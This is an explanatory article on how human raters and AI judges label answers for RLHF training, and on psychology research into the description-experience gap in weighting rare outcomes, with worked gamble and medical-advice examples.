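# Human feedback for AI training: judging outcomes from descriptions and from experience

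## What do raters see when they judge an AI's answer?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method of training an AI model using people's judgments of its outputs. Developers first train a language model to continue text, then use RLHF to make it follow instructions and behave like an assistant. They pay raters, also called labelers or annotators, to compare texts the model has written. They then train a second model to predict the raters' choices, and train the first model to produce text that the second model scores highly.

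A rater reads pieces of text and picks the better one. The rater almost never learns what the person who asked the question did with the answer or how it turned out. This matters partly because psychologists have found that people treat rare outcomes differently when they read about them than when they experience them. How far that finding applies to AI training depends on what raters see and what their employers tell them to look for.

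### From a prompt to a trained model

One of the fullest public accounts of the procedure is already history. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, described how OpenAI turned its language model GPT-3 into an assistant called InstructGPT. About 40 contractors first wrote sample answers for GPT-3 to imitate. The feedback part then went like this:

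1. The model takes a prompt, usually one that a customer had typed, and writes between four and nine answers to it.
2. A rater ranks the answers from best to worst. Every ranking breaks down into pairs, so four answers yield 6 comparisons and nine yield 36. In the simplest case there are two answers, A and B, and one choice.
3. A reward model (a model fitted to raters' labels) learns to give each answer a single number, with higher numbers for the answers that raters preferred.
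4. The language model practises on about 31,000 prompts with no human labels. It writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and the training algorithm shifts the language model toward answers that score higher. A penalty keeps it from straying too far from where it started.

Each round of training ends as soon as the answer is scored. No user acts on the answer, so its possible consequences affect training only to the extent that the score reflects them, and the score can reflect them only through raters' choices.

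The reward model gets from choices to numbers by way of the Bradley-Terry model, which Bradley and Terry published in 1952 as a way to turn paired comparisons into scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of the two answers. Suppose the reward model gives A a score of 2 and B a score of 1. The difference is 1, and the formula gives 1 / (1 + e^−1), or about 0.73, which means that about 73 raters in 100 would be expected to pick A. With a difference of 3, the prediction rises to about 95 in 100. Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. The penalty for each comparison is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the rater's choice. When the difference is 1, the penalty is about 0.31 if the rater picks A and 1.31 if the rater picks B. If 90 raters in 100 pick A, the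 difference settles near ln(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2.

Only the difference between the two scores matters. Adding 5 to both changes nothing, so a score has no natural unit of benefit or harm. The formula also recovers how often raters prefer A, but not why. A rater who picks A because it reads better gives the same label as one who picks A after weighing a one-in-a-thousand danger, and if no rater thinks of the danger, it does not affect r_A. The machine-learning researcher Nathan Lambert, in *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a lecture from his course on RLHF, lists what a reward model combines into one number: helpfulness, honesty, tone, format and length, along with the rater's psychology and the interface the rater used.

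### Raters who watched and raters who read

In an influential early version of the method, raters saw what happened. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained simulated robots and Atari-playing programs on people's comparisons of short video clips. A contractor watched two clips, each one to two seconds long, and clicked the one in which better things happened, or chose "tie" or "can't tell". Each choice took three to five seconds on average, and a task needed several hundred to several thousand of them. Contractors had to play an Atari game for five minutes before rating it. The instructions for the robot tasks read: "Only decide on events you actually witness in the clip." Under the Atari instructions, a clip that showed the player's death was bad, but one that began just after it counted as average play.

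So these raters had to judge little more than how bad it is to lose a ship. The program learned by playing how often a given style of play loses ships, because its training added up predicted rewards over a very long run of games. But a rater of written advice doesn't see what happens when someone follows it, and has to account for both how bad a possible harm would be and how likely it is with a single click.

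OpenAI's raters for InstructGPT saw the prompt beside one output at a time, scored the output from 1 to 7, and answered yes-or-no questions, such as whether it contained violent content or gave harmful advice. They then ranked all the outputs on a second screen. Early in the project, they also marked whether each output was "potentially harmful", but Ouyang and colleagues dropped that label because it required too much speculation about how people would end up using the outputs. Raters can answer most of the replacement questions from the text alone, such as whether it denigrates a protected class, but judging whether an output gives harmful advice still requires them to predict its effects.

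Under the written instructions for InstructGPT's final evaluations, raters also had to make forecasts. The instructions defined a harmless output as one that should not cause physical, psychological or social harm to people, or damage to property or the environment. When two outputs were harmful in different ways, raters had to judge which was more likely to hurt an end user, and mark a tie if the task did not make this clear. In borderline cases, they were to consider which output they would rather receive from a customer assistant. When collecting training labels, OpenAI had instead prioritized helpfulness over both truthfulness and harmlessness.

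The raters who produced the training labels agreed with one another about 73% of the time, which is respectable for such a loosely defined task. This figure measures how similarly raters judged an answer, but it can't show whether they foresaw what the answer would lead to. If they all overlooked the same consequence, they would agree more often.

### Raters, criteria and AI judges in 2025 and 2026

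Companies rarely publish the instructions they give raters, so recent practice is harder to describe. The best public evidence is *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), a dataset from the chip maker NVIDIA with more than 40,000 comparisons from over 6,400 raters in 77 countries and regions. Raters for science questions needed a relevant degree, and raters for code needed work experience in software. Three to five raters judged each pair of responses on a six-step scale, from "Response 1 is much better" to "Response 2 is much better", and justified their rating in a sentence or two. They could use a search engine to check facts but could not use AI tools.

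Raters follow several pages of guidelines and score each response on correctness, clarity, complexity of language, length and overall helpfulness. None of the five scales measures what would happen to someone who acted on the response. Raters must also flag any request for medical, legal, financial or insurance advice and leave it unrated. This precaution is understandable, but it means one of the largest open collections of human preferences leaves out the kinds of advice where a rare bad outcome matters most.

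Wang and colleagues then clean the labels by keeping the three ratings of each pair that agree best and discarding the pair if even those are far apart. This removes careless ratings. It would presumably also remove the rating of the one rater in five who noticed an unlikely danger in an otherwise pleasing answer, since that rating would also look like an outlier.

Paid raters are only one source of labels. Many products also collect a thumbs up or down from users, who asked the question themselves. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) notes that such ratings for Anthropic's Claude cover a whole conversation and don't record how the user would have rated a different answer. Another large share of labels comes from AI judges, which are models that do the rater's job. Lambert, in *Preference Data*, a chapter of his textbook on RLHF, writes that nobody outside the companies knows the balance of human and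 AI labels behind the latest models. Anthropic says that Claude uses the company's written constitution, a long statement of the values Anthropic wants it to have, to produce training data that include rankings of possible responses.

The Chinese company DeepSeek went further with its model DeepSeek-V4. According to the model's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company stopped using conventional reward models, which output a single number, for tasks whose answers are hard to verify. Instead, the language model itself judges answers against written criteria, and DeepSeek reports needing only a minimal set of human annotations.

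Such a list of criteria is a rubric. In the usual scheme, which *EvoRubrics* (2026) sets out, each criterion has a weight, and an AI judge decides separately whether the answer meets each one. The answer's score is the weight of the criteria it meets divided by the weight of all the criteria. If three criteria weigh 5, 3 and 2, an answer that meets the first two scores 0.8. The method is cheap. *Autorubric* (2026) reports that AI judging cost about $12 for a small training run on 402 prompts, with about seven expert-curated criteria per prompt. The trained model improved most on criteria about style, phrasing and format, but still failed to meet some criteria about content and facts.

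An AI judge with a rubric does not need to predict what will happen to the user, because whoever wrote the rubric was supposed to have done that. Sometimes the writer is well placed to do so, as with the physicians whose criteria *Rubricon* (2026) used to test a model on health questions. The model had been trained on machine-written rubrics, and an AI judge did the marking in both training and testing. But a rare harm affects the score only if it falls under one of the criteria, and *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026), by researchers at Meta, reports that rubrics often lack coverage. A rubric also does not settle how AI judges themselves treat rare outcomes.

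### Four ways to learn about an outcome

"Judging an answer by its consequences" can mean several things that are easy to run together. Take someone who asks a chatbot about a headache and gets the advice to rest and wait. A person judging that advice could be in any of these positions:

1. Stated odds. The person reads the possible outcomes along with their probabilities, for instance that 1 in 1,000 people who wait with such a headache come to serious harm. Psychologists call a choice made on this footing a decision from description.
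2. Imagined consequences. The person reads the advice and nothing more, and has to think up what might follow and guess how likely it is.
3. One consequence. The person learns what happened to a single user who took the advice.
4. Many consequences. The person meets the outcomes of many users one at a time, with no stated probabilities. A choice made after this is a decision from experience.

Most people who rate written answers have to imagine the consequences. In laboratory studies that compare description with experience, people given descriptions are told the odds. Both groups are reading, but this difference matters for rare outcomes, so the laboratory results may not apply directly to raters. Someone told that an outcome has a 1 in 1,000 chance may give it too much or too little weight, but will almost certainly know it is possible. A rater who has only the advice may never think of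 it, or may think of nothing else if, for example, the outcome is a brain haemorrhage and a relative once had one.

These ways of judging overlap. An NVIDIA rater who looks up how often a drug causes bleeding is now judging from stated odds. A nurse who rates the headache advice can draw on years of remembered patients, and a programmer can run the code and immediately see whether it works. A user who comes back a week later to press thumbs down has seen what happened only in their own case.

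Suppose a rater compares two answers to the headache question. Answer A says that it is probably tension and recommends water and rest. Answer B says the same and adds the warning signs that should send a person to hospital. Suppose also (the figures are invented) that 1 in 1,000 of the people who ask has something dangerous, that only B gets this person to a doctor in time, and that missing the case is 10,000 times as bad as the slight worry and extra reading that B causes each person who asks. A then does ten times as much harm as B overall, and B stays the better answer as long as the danger is more common than 1 in 10,000. A rater who acts as if it were 1 in 100,000 will pick A, and the reward model will learn to score reassuring answers higher.

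Following up on a real user would seldom correct this, since 999 times in 1,000 the rater would find that the headache had gone away. If the rater followed up on ten users, there would be a 99% chance that all of them were fine. Even after 1,000 users, there would be about a 37% chance of not having met a dangerous case. A rater who sees only the two answers has less to go on than this, yet still has to decide how much weight to give that one person in a thousand, and may give too much, too little, or none.

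## Do people treat rare outcomes differently when they read about them and when they meet them?

In laboratory gambles, people treat rare outcomes differently when they read about them than when they experience them, and the difference is often large enough to reverse the majority's choice. Most people who read that a choice carries a 10% chance of a large loss will pay a little to avoid it, but most who learn about the same choice by trying it out, one outcome at a time, will take the chance. Psychologists call this systematic difference the description-experience gap.

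Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004) used a vaccine to illustrate the difference between reading about a rare outcome and experiencing it in *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*. Parents who look up the combined vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough find that up to 1 child in 1,000 develops a high fever and about 1 in 14,000 has a seizure. Their doctor knows the same figures, but has also vaccinated many children and has probably never seen a seizure follow. If choices depend on how people learned about a rare outcome, the parents and the doctor may disagree about the vaccine even though they agree on the facts.

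### One gamble and three ways to meet it

Most of the evidence comes from small gambles for money, because an experimenter can fix both the outcomes and the odds. One of them is enough to show how the gap works. The player chooses between:

- a 10% chance of losing 32 points and a 90% chance of losing nothing
- losing 3 points for sure

The expected value of an option is its average result over many plays, calculated by multiplying each outcome by its probability and adding the products. A player who gambles loses 0.1 × 32 = 3.2 points on average, slightly more than the sure loss of 3. But on nine plays out of ten, the gambler loses nothing and does 3 points better than with the sure loss. The choice depends almost entirely on how much weight the player gives to the rare loss of 32.

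Some participants, the readers, see the options written out as above and choose. The others see two unlabelled buttons on a computer screen, one for the gamble and one for the sure loss, and each click draws one outcome. Researchers use three versions of the button task, which differ in what a click costs and how much it reveals.

Under free sampling, people can click the buttons free of charge for as long as they like, then make a single choice that counts. One person might see 0, 0, 0, −32, 0 from one button and −3, −3 from the other before choosing. *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap* (Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig, 2018) found a median of only 20 draws, or 14 when one option was a sure thing. The nearest counterpart in AI training would be a rater who reads case histories of past users before choosing between two answers.

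In repeated choice with partial feedback, every click affects the player's total payoff, and the player sees only the result of the button they pressed. To learn more about a button, they have to press it and accept the result. A user who keeps following a chatbot's advice without learning what different advice would have led to is in roughly this position.

With full feedback, people see the results of both the option they chose and the one they didn't. In *Testing the somatic marker hypothesis in decisions-from-experience with non-stationary outcome probabilities*, Wright and Rakow (2023) had 36 people choose 100 times between two "money machines" and showed them each time what the other machine would have paid. A programmer who runs both of a model's proposed fixes gets similar feedback, but few people who ask for medical or financial advice do.

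### The founding experiments

Barron and Erev (2003), in *Small feedback‐based decisions and their limited correspondence to description‐based decisions*, had people choose repeatedly with partial feedback. Blavatskyy (2003), in *Note on "Small Feedback-based Decisions and Their Limited Correspondence to Description-based Decisions"*, lists the results for eight of their problems, averaged over 400 rounds. People took the gamble above 60% of the time. When the same numbers were gains, they chose a sure 3 over a 10% chance of winning 32 in 72% of rounds. They also chose an 80% chance of winning 4 over a sure 3 63% of the time. When Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky gave people that last choice in writing in 1979, only 20% chose the gamble.

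In all three cases people chose as if the rare outcome mattered little, whether it was losing 32, winning 32 or getting nothing. Some of the other majorities were narrow. People took a 90% chance of winning 10 over a sure 9 only 56% of the time. The experiment was also small, with 48 participants according to Blavatskyy or 24 according to Wulff and colleagues.

Barron and Erev changed two things at once. Their participants experienced the outcomes instead of reading about them, but they also chose hundreds of times, and someone who will play hundreds of rounds may care less about a single bad one. Hertwig and colleagues separated the two changes by using free sampling, where people see many outcomes but make only one real choice. They recruited 100 students at the Technion, a university in Haifa. Half read descriptions and half sampled. Each student faced three of six problems, so each percentage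 in the table is based on 25 people. A point was worth 2 cents, on top of $4.50 for turning up.

| Choice (first option or second option) | Rare outcome | Readers who took the first option | Samplers who took the first option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of losing 32, or losing 3 for sure | losing 32 | 36% | 72% |
| 80% chance of losing 4, or losing 3 for sure | losing nothing | 72% | 44% |
| 80% chance of winning 4, or winning 3 for sure | winning nothing | 36% | 88% |
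| 10% chance of winning 32, or winning 3 for sure | winning 32 | 48% | 20% |
| 20% chance of winning 4, or 25% chance of winning 3 | winning 4 | 64% | 44% |
| 2.5% chance of winning 32, or 25% chance of winning 3 | winning 32 | 64% | 12% |

On the gamble in the top row, 64% of readers took the sure loss, compared with 28% of samplers. The two groups differed by an average of 36 percentage points across the six problems, and the difference was statistically significant on every problem except the choice between a 20% and a 25% chance.

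With 25 people in each group, no single row is very reliable. The top row compares 9 people with 18, and the 95% margin of error on that difference is about 26 percentage points either way. The pattern across the rows is stronger evidence for the gap. All six differences run in the direction that Hertwig and colleagues had predicted. The samplers made one real choice and Barron and Erev's participants made hundreds, yet the two sets of percentages were closely correlated (0.93), so repetition can't be the main reason for the gap.

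In the second row, the readers gamble and the samplers lean toward safety. Experience makes people respond less to the rare outcome, whether it is a disaster or a lucky escape, rather than simply making them bolder. If something similar happened to people judging AI advice, they would give it too little credit for rare large benefits as well as too little blame for rare harms.

### The prospect-theory calculation

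For decades, researchers based theories of risky choice almost entirely on experiments in which people read descriptions of their options. Hertwig and colleagues cite a literature search that found 226 experimental choices between a two-outcome gamble and a sure thing of equal expected value, and people made all 226 from descriptions.

The most influential of those theories is prospect theory, which Kahneman and Tversky published in 1979 and revised in *Advances in Prospect Theory* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1992). It changes both parts of the expected value calculation. It replaces the amount lost with a felt value that grows more slowly than the amount, so losing 32 feels less than 32 times as bad as losing 1. It replaces the probability with a decision weight, which is how much the outcome counts in the choice.

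With the 1992 figures for losses, the felt size of a loss of x is x^0.88. The full formula also multiplies losses by 2.25, because people mind losing more than they enjoy winning. Both options in the gamble involve only losses, so the multiplier applies to both sides and can't change which is worse. The weight for a loss with probability p is:

w(p) = p^0.69 / (p^0.69 + (1 − p)^0.69)^(1/0.69)

For p = 0.1, the top of the fraction is about 0.204 and the bottom is about 1.2, so the weight is 0.17. A reader described by this curve treats a 10% chance as if it were about 17%. The curve also raises 1% to about 4%, and lowers 50% to 45% and 90% to 77%. This pattern, called probability weighting, can explain two habits that otherwise seem inconsistent, buying lottery tickets and buying insurance, since in both cases people pay extra because of something unlikely.

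The gamble then works out like this:

- The sure loss feels like 3^0.88, or 2.6.
- A loss of 32 feels like 32^0.88, or 21.1. At a weight of 0.17, the gamble comes to 3.6. That is worse than 2.6, so the reader takes the sure loss.
- If the same person took the 10% at face value, the gamble would come to 2.1. That is better than 2.6, so the person would take the risk.

The break-even weight is 2.6 / 21.1, or about 12.5%. People who treat the big loss as more likely than that should take the sure loss, and people who treat it as less likely should gamble.

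The usual summary of this research is that people overweight rare outcomes when they read about them and underweight them when they meet them. The second claim is less certain. If people feel losses in proportion to their size, the break-even weight is 3/32, or 9.4%, and a sampler who gambles must be treating the 10% as less than it is. If they feel losses as prospect theory describes, a sampler can take the 10% at face value and still gamble. Across all six problems, the same calculation (with the theory's slightly different curve for gains) predicts the samplers' majority choice in five when it takes probabilities at face value. With the theory's probability weights, it predicts the readers' majority choice in five, and the one miss is a near tie. Samplers therefore gave rare outcomes less weight than readers did, but whether they gave them too little depends on how one assumes people feel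 about the amounts.

Researchers infer these weights from choices rather than measuring them directly, which is why Hertwig and colleagues write that people choose "as if" they underweight rare outcomes. Researchers compare the inferred weights with the true odds, so a sampler who never drew the loss of 32 will seem to give it no weight, even if they weighed everything they saw sensibly. Blavatskyy pointed out that the majority choices in Barron and Erev's eight problems also fit a rule that uses no weights, which is to take whichever option is more likely to pay better this time. Someone following that rule would take the gamble, since it beats the sure loss nine times in ten.

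### Neither group is the standard of truth

Neither readers nor samplers consistently favored the option with the higher expected value. On the gamble, the readers' choice was better, but only slightly (an expected loss of 3 against 3.2). On the 80% chance of winning 4, the samplers' choice was better, since that option is worth 3.2 and the sure win only 3. Across the six problems, readers picked the option with the higher expected value 51% of the time and samplers 41%, compared with the 50% expected from choosing at random. Choosing the worse option made little difference, because the two options never differed by more than 0.2 points in expected value, or less than half a cent.

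Wulff and colleagues found something similar for readers in a larger pool of studies, where readers chose the option with the higher expected value in a median of 55% of cases. Samplers chose the button with the better average among their own draws 66% of the time if they had seen every possible outcome, and 89% of the time if they had missed one. Samplers mostly go by what they have seen, which can mislead them because a small sample often doesn't resemble the true odds.

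Expected value doesn't settle the choice either. Someone who would be ruined by losing 32 has good reason to accept a sure loss of 3 instead. The argument for using averages is strongest for someone who faces the same choice many times, as an AI developer does and a single user doesn't. If a million people faced the gamble and a model steered them all toward the risk, together they would lose about 3.2 million points instead of 3 million, and chance would change that total very little. The average is therefore close to the actual result for the developer. But each user loses either 32 or nothing, and some could reasonably want more caution than the average calls for.

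Giving raters experience to improve their labels would probably change how much weight they give to rare outcomes. Depending on where they started, it could move them away from a sensible weight as easily as toward one. Readers in these experiments were told the odds, which most raters aren't, so there is no reason to assume that raters start by overweighting rare outcomes.

### The size of the gap across studies

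Wulff and colleagues collected 80 data sets from studies that used free sampling. In these studies, 4,400 people made about 45,000 decisions from experience, and 2,208 people made about 31,000 decisions from description. The researchers had the original data for most of the studies, so they could examine the individual draws.

The gap between readers and samplers was measured in two ways. The simpler measure tests whether samplers chose as if they gave the rarest outcome in a problem less weight than readers did. If so, samplers should choose an option containing a rare prize less often than readers do, and an option containing a rare loss more often. The other measure is how much more often prospect theory, with its standard parameter values, correctly predicts readers' choices than samplers' choices. On the simpler measure, the gap averaged 9.7 percentage points and ran in the expected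 direction in 21 of 33 data sets. On the prospect-theory measure, it averaged 13.4 points and ran in the expected direction in 29 of 35. Correcting for studies that may have gone unpublished did not change the result, and it made no difference whether people were paid according to their choices.

These averages are far below the 36 points of 2004. The main reason is that they mix two types of problem:

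| Set-up and type of choice | Gap on the simple measure (points) | Gap on the prospect-theory measure (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Free sampling, risky against safe | 19.7 | 20.1 |
| Free sampling, two risky options | 2.1 | 7.5 |
| Partial feedback, risky against safe | 22.8 | 20.2 |
| Partial feedback, two risky options | 7.9 | 1.1 |

A later review, *A Description–Experience Framework of the Psychology of Risk* (Hertwig and Wulff, 2021), gives slightly different figures for the same meta-analysis. With free sampling, the gap is 18.7 points when one option is safe and 7 when both are risky. With partial feedback, the gaps are 22.7 and 7.9 points. By either set of figures, learning from experience instead of description shifts about one choice in five when someone weighs a gamble against a sure thing. When both options are gambles, the shift is small, and in two cells of the table it is too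 small to distinguish from zero.

The partial-feedback rows rest on less evidence, nine comparisons found in a secondary search. The gaps range from slightly below zero to 39 points. Wulff and colleagues give no pooled figure for full feedback, but they list a 2011 experiment by Camilleri and Newell that compared the set-ups directly. In that experiment, people chose as if they underweighted rare outcomes under both full and partial feedback.

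In the headache example, the rater's choice resembles one between a sure loss and a gamble, where the laboratory gap is widest. The answer with the warning signs almost certainly worries everyone a little, while the reassuring answer does most people no harm but seriously harms one in a thousand. Much safety advice similarly asks people to accept a small, nearly certain loss now to avoid a rare large one. Either answer to a medical question could turn out badly, but treating the choice as one between two risky options, which would suggest a small gap, misses this difference. The comparison is inferred from the structure of the choices, though, and nobody in these experiments was judging advice.

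The gap also depends on how rare the outcome is. For a gamble against a sure thing under free sampling, the simple measure gives a gap of 23.5 points when the rare outcome has a probability of roughly 15% or less, and 17.1 points when it is more common. Hertwig and Wulff report 13.3 points for probabilities of 5% and lower, but that figure covers both types of problem. These results don't establish that the gap would be even bigger for the harms that worry AI developers, which are much rarer than the outcomes tested. The rarest outcome in the six problems of 2004 had a probability of 2.5%, which makes it 25 times as common as the dangerous headache.

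The prospect-theory curve gives a 1 in 1,000 risk the weight of about 8 in 1,000. That figure extends the curve well beyond the gambles discussed here, and people told of a 1 in 1,000 risk may just as well round it down to nothing. A reader who followed the curve would clearly prefer the answer with the warning signs. Someone who looked at 20 past cases would almost certainly see no harm, and would most likely prefer the reassuring answer. If both predictions held, description and experience would lead almost everyone to opposite preferences.

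### Medicine, money and shopping

Raters do not judge lotteries, so it matters whether the gap appears elsewhere. Hertwig and Wulff list more than ten other areas in which researchers have found that reading and experience led to different judgments, including medical decisions, financial risk-taking and consumer choice. They add that not all of these differences involve giving rare outcomes too much or too little weight.

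In 2015, Wulff, Hills and Hertwig ran a consumer choice experiment that used consumer ratings instead of payoffs, with up to ten possible outcomes per problem. About 60 people took part, and they typically sampled 16 to 20 ratings before choosing. The financial experiments that Wulff and colleagues cite mostly combine a written description with simulated returns, so they are better evidence about a possible remedy than about the difference between reading alone and experience alone.

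The pattern changes for medical choices, which are closest to the cases where bad AI advice could do serious harm. Wright and Rakow describe an experiment in which Lejarraga and colleagues showed people the day-by-day outcomes of treatments with different rates of side effects, and compared these choices with equivalent ones about money. Wulff and colleagues report the fitted weighting curves, in which one number measures how strongly choices respond to differences in probability, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (fully). For money, this number was similar for readers (0.89) and samplers (0.81). For side effects, it was 0.20 for readers and 0.53 for samplers. People who read about a side effect seem to have responded to the possibility and paid little attention to how often it happened, while those who saw the daily outcomes paid more attention to the rate.

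Lejarraga and colleagues' analysis also found that both groups overweighted rare outcomes, so on this evidence samplers do not underweight side effects. With only 30 people in each condition, the numbers could easily shift. Still, the finding is a reason not to assume that the result from the money gamble holds for health advice. An unpleasant side effect may hold people's attention more than 64 cents does.

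Hertwig and colleagues cite a 1993 study by Weber and others, in which physicians properly took account of how common a disease was when they knew this from their own practice, but not when they were given it as a number. If the finding holds for physicians who write marking criteria for AI answers, giving them the published rate of a complication may help less than one would hope, because they would rely on how often they have seen it in their own clinic. They have most likely never seen a complication that affects 1 patient in 14,000.

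## Why does the gap arise, and when does it shrink or reverse?

Much of the gap arises because people who learn from experience often choose without ever having seen the rare outcome. When experimenters show everyone the rare outcome as often as it actually occurs, the gap shrinks, though some of it usually remains. Researchers disagree about what causes the rest. Possible causes include fading memories, unease about unconfirmed odds, and difficulty with written probabilities.

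### Small samples

People who sample a gamble and a sure thing typically draw 14 times in all, or seven times from each if they split the draws evenly. In the earlier choice between a 10% chance of losing 32 points and a sure loss of 3, the chance that all seven draws from the gamble miss the loss is 0.9^7, or about 48%. Someone who has seen only zeros from the gamble sees no reason to accept a sure loss of 3 instead.

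The other 52% see the loss at least once. Even one loss in seven draws is a rate of 14%, higher than the true rate, so the gamble looks worse to them than it is, with an average loss of at least 4.6 points. Small samples therefore don't make the loss look rarer on average. A gap can still arise if people respond more strongly when they see no loss. Suppose, using invented figures, that 90% of those who see only zeros take the gamble, and a third of those who see the loss also take it. About 60% of samplers would then take the risk (0.48 × 0.90 + 0.52 × 0.33).

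In the 2004 experiment by Hertwig and colleagues, 72% of people who sampled the outcomes took the gamble, compared with 36% of those who read a description. If the invented figures were right, small samples would produce about two-thirds of this difference. Small samples also miss rarer outcomes more often. Seven draws miss a 5% outcome 70% of the time and a 2.5% outcome 84% of the time.

### The sampling-error dispute

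Fox and Hadar (2006), in *"Decisions from experience" = sampling error + prospect theory*, argued that sampling error was enough to explain the gap. They reanalyzed the 2004 data, replacing the true probabilities with the frequencies people had actually seen, or with people's own estimates. The standard prospect-theory curve, which overweights small probabilities, then explained the samplers' choices reasonably well. On this account, readers and samplers treat probabilities in the same way, but samplers have the wrong probabilities, which more data would correct.

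Averaging can also create the appearance of a gap, as Aydogan and Gao (2020) point out in *Experience and rationality under risk*. Suppose everyone draws five times from the gamble, and half never see the loss while half see it once. If they all apply the prospect-theory curve to what they saw, those who saw no loss give it a weight of 0, and those who saw one give it 26%, the curve's weight for a 20% chance. The average weight is 13%. A reader who applies the same curve to the true 10% chance gives the loss a weight of 17%. An experimenter who looked only at the group averages would conclude that samplers and readers weigh probabilities differently, although everyone used the same curve.

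To find out whether anything else contributes to the gap, experimenters have to control what people see. Ungemach, Chater and Stewart (2009) made each person's draws match the true odds, and the weighting curve fitted to the choices still underweighted rare outcomes. Hau, Pleskac and colleagues (2008), in *The Description–Experience Gap in Risky Choice*, required people to draw large samples and found a nearly straight curve, which means that people weighted outcomes roughly by their probabilities. In both experiments, though, the computer put each outcome back before the next draw, so people could never be sure they had seen every possible outcome.

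In *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, Barron and Ursino (2013) removed that doubt by letting people sample the entire set of outcomes, and the gap persisted. But their design could show only that samplers gave rare outcomes less weight than readers did, not whether that weight was too low.

To answer that, Aydogan and Gao first measured how each of 89 students valued different amounts of money. They then had each student choose between a sure amount and a gamble that paid either a larger or a smaller prize. They set the sure amount so that the student would find both options equally attractive if they took the probabilities at face value. A student who chose the gamble was therefore giving the larger prize too much weight, and one who chose the sure amount was giving it too little. Some students read what an urn of 20 balls contained, while the others drew every ball,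 one at a time, without putting any back.

The students who drew the balls gave rare outcomes less weight than the readers did, so the gap remained, but they didn't clearly underweight those outcomes. According to the fitted curves, readers gave a 5% chance of the larger prize a weight of about 10%, while students who had drawn every ball gave it about 5%, which is correct. For a 5% chance of the smaller prize, the weights were about 41% for readers and 33% for those who drew. Both groups were pessimistic about gambles in general, which raises these last two figures, but the students who drew still gave the rare smaller prize far too much weight. The difference between the two curves could be due to chance, although the groups' choices differed significantly.

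An experiment at the University of Nottingham separated the possible causes further. Its 198 participants judged gambles in the form of card decks with two colors, and everyone knew what each color paid. One group read the percentages. The other four turned over cards:

- One group saw all 40 cards in the deck, knew that this was the whole deck, and had a record of the cards on screen while choosing.
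- One group saw the whole deck and knew it, but had no record.
- One group saw the whole deck and had the record, but nobody told them that the deck was complete.
- One group had a record of only 18 cards, so that the rare color turned up either too often or too seldom.

Across all the card-turning groups, the gap was 9.35 percentage points, almost the same as the 9.7 points that Wulff and colleagues found over many studies. Seeing the rare color too seldom was the only cause with a statistically significant effect of its own. Turning cards instead of reading percentages, having no record, and not knowing whether the deck was complete each pushed choices in the same direction, but too weakly to distinguish from chance. When the experimenters fitted weighting curves, they did find a gap without sampling error between people who read percentages and people who had no record, for small chances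 of a large prize. With representative samples, every group overweighted rare outcomes.

The evidence doesn't show what percentage of the gap each cause explains. But for a single choice after a period of sampling, Fox and Hadar seem to have been right about the largest cause and wrong that it was the only one. The rest of the gap is small and has no agreed explanation. Haines, Kvam and Turner (2023) describe different weighting of probabilities as a leading explanation of the gap, but add that the mechanism behind it has been hard to specify in a formal theory.

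### Memory and recency

Someone who has seen a rare outcome may still choose as if it never happens if they don't recall it when choosing. Older memories fade, or later ones interfere with them, so people tend to rely on recent outcomes, which effectively shrinks their sample. A person who draws 20 times from the gamble has only a 12% chance of never seeing a loss that has a 10% chance of occurring on each draw. If they rely on just the last five draws, the chance that those include no loss is 59%.

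The Nottingham result fits this explanation, though only weakly. Taking away the record reduced the weight people gave to rare outcomes, and this effect was clearer than that of leaving them unsure about the deck. But people without a record may also distrust their impression of the odds because they know they forget things, so forgetting may not be the only cause.

*LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns* (2025), which compares language models with people, summarizes two findings about how recent outcomes affect human choices. A surprising result makes people more likely to switch on the next round, even when the surprise was a good result from the option they had picked. The influence of a rare outcome also rises and falls over the following rounds instead of fading steadily, so how much a rare loss counts depends on how many rounds have passed since it occurred.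 Researchers call this rise and fall the wavy recency effect.

The gap may also depend on whether people are asked to choose or to estimate. When experimenters had people choose repeatedly between a sure loss of 3 points and a 15% chance of losing 20, which both lose 3 points on average, people overestimated how often the rare loss happened but chose as if it happened less often than it did. If raters are similar, a developer who asks them how likely a harm is could reach a different conclusion from one who asks which answer they prefer.

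### Extreme outcomes and even odds

Rarity can't fully explain the gap, because a gap also appears when no outcome is rare. Ludvig and Spetch (2011), in *Of Black Swans and Tossed Coins*, had students choose between colored doors on a screen. One door always paid 20 points, and another paid 40 or nothing with equal probability. Two more doors worked the same way with losses. The students also chose between written versions of such gambles, with no immediate feedback.

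When the 56 students whose data counted read the options, they leaned toward the sure gain and the risky loss, as prospect theory predicts. When they learned by opening doors, both preferences reversed, and they gambled more for gains than for losses. Sampling error can't explain this, because the program made sure that the first few results from each risky door were half good and half bad, and over the whole experiment the better result came up 51.6% of the time for gains and 50.3% for losses. A second experiment with 27 students tested whether the excitement of instant wins and losses caused the reversal. These students learned about the doors first and then chose without feedback, and they still gambled more for gains than for losses.

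Ludvig and Spetch suggested that people might value amounts differently when they learn about them from experience. Later work by the same researchers and others points to memory as an explanation. People remember the best and worst results in a set more easily than those in between. Here the best result (winning 40) was behind the risky gain door and the worst (losing 40) was behind the risky loss door, so memory would draw people toward the first gamble and away from the second.

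That raises a problem for rare disasters, which a small sample can easily miss but which are also extreme. *Rare and extreme outcomes in risky choice* (Mason, Ludvig and colleagues, 2023) tested the two effects together. It analyzed the choices of 241 students, who chose between two doors and saw after each choice what both would have paid. The rare result was the best or worst in the set for half the students, and 0, in the middle of the set, for the rest. The sure option always equaled the gamble's average.

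| Gamble | Sure option | Rare result | Took the gamble |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of losing 40, otherwise nothing | losing 4 | extreme (losing 40) | 79.1% |
| 10% chance of winning 40, otherwise nothing | winning 4 | extreme (winning 40) | 24.4% |
| 90% chance of winning 40, otherwise nothing | winning 36 | not extreme (0) | 91.3% |
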